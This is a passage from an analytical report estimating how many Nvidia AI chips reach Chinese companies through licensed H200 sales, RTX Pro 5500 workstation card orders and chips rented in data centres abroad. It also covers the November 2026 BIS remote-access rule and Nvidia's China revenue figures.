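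Who holds a chip is still useful evidence. The US government had approved only about ten Chinese buyers of the H200 by May, and its rules exclude companies and universities on the Entity List. Northwestern Polytechnical University is on that list, so if its two cards arrived, someone almost certainly broke American rules, even if the chips first entered China under another buyer's licence.

Nvidia and BIS could go further by comparing a chip's serial number with the records of licensed shipments. Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 requiring owners who move more than 100 restricted chips abroad within three months to report the chips' serial numbers and new location. Under this rule, legal sales would do much less to hide smuggling, because a chip without a matching report would stand out. To use this method in a count, journalists and outside researchers would still need access to the records,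 or at least to totals drawn from them.

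## Which legal flows do the H200 counts miss?

No H200 count includes the slower Nvidia cards that Chinese companies can legally buy without an export licence, or the Nvidia chips they can legally rent in data centres abroad. Reporters have published the cards' model, price and order volume, but few of the cards were due to arrive before 2027. Chinese companies already use rented chips, but nobody has published a reliable total.

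### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by October 2026 the three companies had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Two of its sources put orders from all Chinese customers above six million. Nvidia designed the card for workstations, powerful desktop computers for professionals. HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from a Hungarian hardware site, lists the card with 84 gigabytes of memory and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card.

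American limits are looser for workstation cards than for data-centre chips. Since 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres has needed no licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure used in the H200 rule, is below 4,800. The buyer's intended use doesn't affect this test. Three internet companies are unlikely to want three million cards for workstations, and according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), Chinese buyers mainly want the cards for inference.

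The limit also gives a ceiling for converting the orders into H100-equivalents. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so a card that meets the limit is worth at most:

**4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.30 H100-equivalents**

The RTX Pro 5500 has the same number of cores as the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of about 6,700, so Nvidia would have to run the new card more slowly to stay under the limit. At the limit, it would still be twice as fast as the H20, which needs a licence. Washington restricted the H20 for its memory bandwidth, and workstation cards use slower memory. The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes a second, less than half that of the H20.

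| What the figure covers | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 3 million | 910,000 |
| All Chinese orders | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| Share of all orders that Nvidia might fill (5–10%) | 300,000–600,000 | 91,000–180,000 |
| Deliveries that buyers expect by early March 2027 | about 60,000 | 18,000 |
| One large buyer's projection of deliveries by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 210,000 |

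The orders are a very poor guide to deliveries. Chinese customers had ordered six million of the cards, but one of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested, and another said the company could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027.

Bloomberg's sources expected thousands of cards by December 2026 and tens of thousands in February 2027. The projection of 700,000 by the end of 2027 comes from a single buyer's internal documents but is roughly in line with Nvidia's warning. If the projection is right, the cards could bring in at least three times the computing power of the licensed H200s that had probably reached the mainland by early November 2026.

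Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia publicly responded to the order story by criticising the export curbs. The curbs help explain why Chinese companies want the RTX PRO 5500, but it is in short supply because TSMC has limited capacity and Nvidia gives priority to more profitable products.

The card's price suggests that buyers are settling for it because better chips are hard to get. It costs about $11,400, or at least $37,600 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $27,000 for an H200. But it offers about 40% more memory per dollar than an H200, which helps in running models.

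Workstation cards are less suitable for large training runs because the links between them are slow. When a company trains a model on many chips, each chip works on different data, and the chips must combine their corrections to the model before the next step. H200s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction. Workstation cards normally use a computer's standard expansion slots, which carry about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

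For a model with seven billion parameters, the corrections take up 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The chips send them at every step, which takes at least 0.03 seconds over NVLink and 0.22 seconds through a slot. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating, but that becomes harder as the model and the cluster grow.

A card that runs a trained model may not need to exchange data with other cards. A 70-gigabyte model fits into 84 gigabytes of memory with some room left for users' requests, so each card can serve its own users. If the RTX Pro 5500 has the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth, it could produce at most 26 tokens a second for one user, compared with 69 on an H200. The largest models don't fit on one card, though, and splitting them across several makes the slow links between cards a problem for inference too.

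Beijing may also limit deliveries of the new card, as it reportedly did with an earlier workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials reportedly want companies to use Chinese processors for inference, which would give them a similar reason to block the new one. But Chinese chipmakers can't make enough chips, and three of the country's largest technology companies would be unlikely to order millions of cards they expected their government to ban. When Bloomberg asked about deliveries, an Nvidia spokesperson criticised both China's limits on American imports and the US export rules, which is only weak evidence that Beijing is holding back this card.

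### Chips in data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was barred from importing. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on Blackwell chips in Malaysia without anyone exporting a chip to China.

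The rules are stricter if the Chinese company owns the chips. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever they planned to install them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which made it less clear whether the requirement still applied.

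Chinese AI companies may have used that uncertainty to obtain Blackwells through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in new guidance that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. But BIS did not order data centres to stop using chips they had received without a valid licence. The guidance lets "bona fide operators" carry on until further notice but does not define the term, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. Such chips are neither clearly lawful nor smuggled into China, so a count of lawful or smuggled chips could easily leave them out.

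EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the remote computing it now wants to control. The best available indication of scale is the size of individual operators. Megaspeed's 136,000 Nvidia chips, for example, probably outnumber all the licensed H200s reflected in Nvidia's revenue up to late October 2026. This shows how many chips one operator can hold, but not how much computing China rents, because it is unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips Chinese customers used.

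### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then narrowed the exemption for renting with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The title of that press release uses the administration's new term for AI.

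The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting computing power to these companies.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing that by an H100's TPP gives about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. About 300 Blackwells would also reach it. Linked data centres that share workloads count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

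| Situation | Who must act | New record |
|---|---|---|
| New chips are for a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Exporter or reseller | Licence application |
| A data centre starts serving them with chips it already has | Its owner or operator | Licence application |
| A data centre was already serving them before the rule | The data centre | Licence application by 17 February 2027 |
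| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exporter or reseller | Licence application, or a report if the buyer's headquarters are in the US |
| A data centre or chip exporter takes on a customer | The data centre or exporter | Checks on the customer's owners |

The February deadline could produce the most useful records. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get a licence by then or "face future export restrictions". If most apply, BIS will have its first broad picture of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The requirement for the five countries should also help, because it covers chips for local companies, even those with no known Chinese customers.

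The data would still be incomplete. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the largest such systems. The same chips could train a language model when they aren't needed for recommendations, so an operator would have to know what its customer was doing to tell whether the exemption applied. Some data centres may also end their Chinese contracts instead of applying, and BIS might then never learn how much those customers had been using.

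Other operators may dispute that they need a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". The public may see little of what BIS learns from operators that do apply, because the law that kept the H200 applications secret also covers theirs.

### What is in the $7.9 billion?

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia booked $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong, while its Hopper shipments to China were worth less than $0.9 billion. The difference of at least $7.0 billion should not be read as unreported chips entering China.

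The two figures measure sales to China differently. Nvidia classifies revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. The Hopper figure covers shipments to China. If a Taiwanese manufacturer bought H200s and built them into servers for Tencent, the chips could count as Hopper shipments to China but as revenue from Taiwan. So the $0.9 billion is not necessarily part of the $7.9 billion.

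Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and manufacturers as well as the companies that run AI models. A firm like Lenovo sells PCs and servers around the world, so some of the chips it buys may never go to China. The $7.9 billion may also include gaming cards, workstation cards, networking equipment and systems for cars. Some of it could be for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad.

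A year earlier, in a quarter with no H20 sales to China, Nvidia booked $4.0 billion from customers headquartered there, which suggests how large these other sales can be.

In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's products outside the data-centre business brought in $7.2 billion worldwide. Even if customers headquartered in China had bought all of them, they would also have needed to buy $0.7 billion of data-centre products to reach $7.9 billion. Licensed H200s could account for that $0.7 billion.

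They more likely bought only part of Nvidia's other products. Nvidia does not publish the share, but if it was half, for example, their data-centre purchases would have been $4.3 billion, and at least $3.4 billion of that would have been something other than licensed Hopper chips. This probably included networking equipment and parts for servers sold abroad.

The RTX Pro 5500 probably explains none of the difference, since buyers expected the first batches only by December. Future deliveries will be hard to pick out because Nvidia reports workstation cards in its Graphics segment, which also includes gaming cards and had worldwide revenue of $7.9 billion in the July quarter. (The similarity to the figure for China is a coincidence.) The 60,000 cards expected by early March would add only about $700 million, spread over more than one quarter.

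The $7.9 billion also leaves out most of the chips that Chinese companies rent. When a Malaysian cloud company buys chips and rents them to a developer in Beijing, Nvidia's customer is the cloud company or the manufacturer that built its servers. The revenue then counts towards the country where that customer has its headquarters, such as Malaysia or Taiwan.

### Which flow is easiest to see?

| Visibility to the public | Flow | What outsiders can see | What they mostly can't see |
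|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Workstation cards sold to China | Model, price, reported orders, open sales listings | Deliveries to each buyer |
| Middle | Chips that Chinese companies own abroad | Some company filings, press reports | Chips held through subsidiaries, whether they had licences |
| Lowest | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Data-centre buildings, some operators' announcements | Customers, how many chips each one uses |

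Workstation cards are easier to trace than chips owned abroad because selling them is legal and buyers can name the model openly. Once deliveries reach the hundreds of thousands, the cards should show up in shops, tenders and perhaps customs data. Chips owned abroad still have a buyer and sit in a particular building, so it might be possible to link them to a Chinese parent company.

Rented chips are the hardest to count, because a customer's use can change from week to week without any chip being sold or moved. A satellite image may show that a data centre in Malaysia is large enough for 10,000 chips, but not whether its customers are in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur.

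BIS will receive applications from data centres that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies, but the RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence application or laboratory test. By the end of 2027, BIS may therefore know more about the chips Chinese companies rent in Malaysia than about several hundred thousand Nvidia cards in China.
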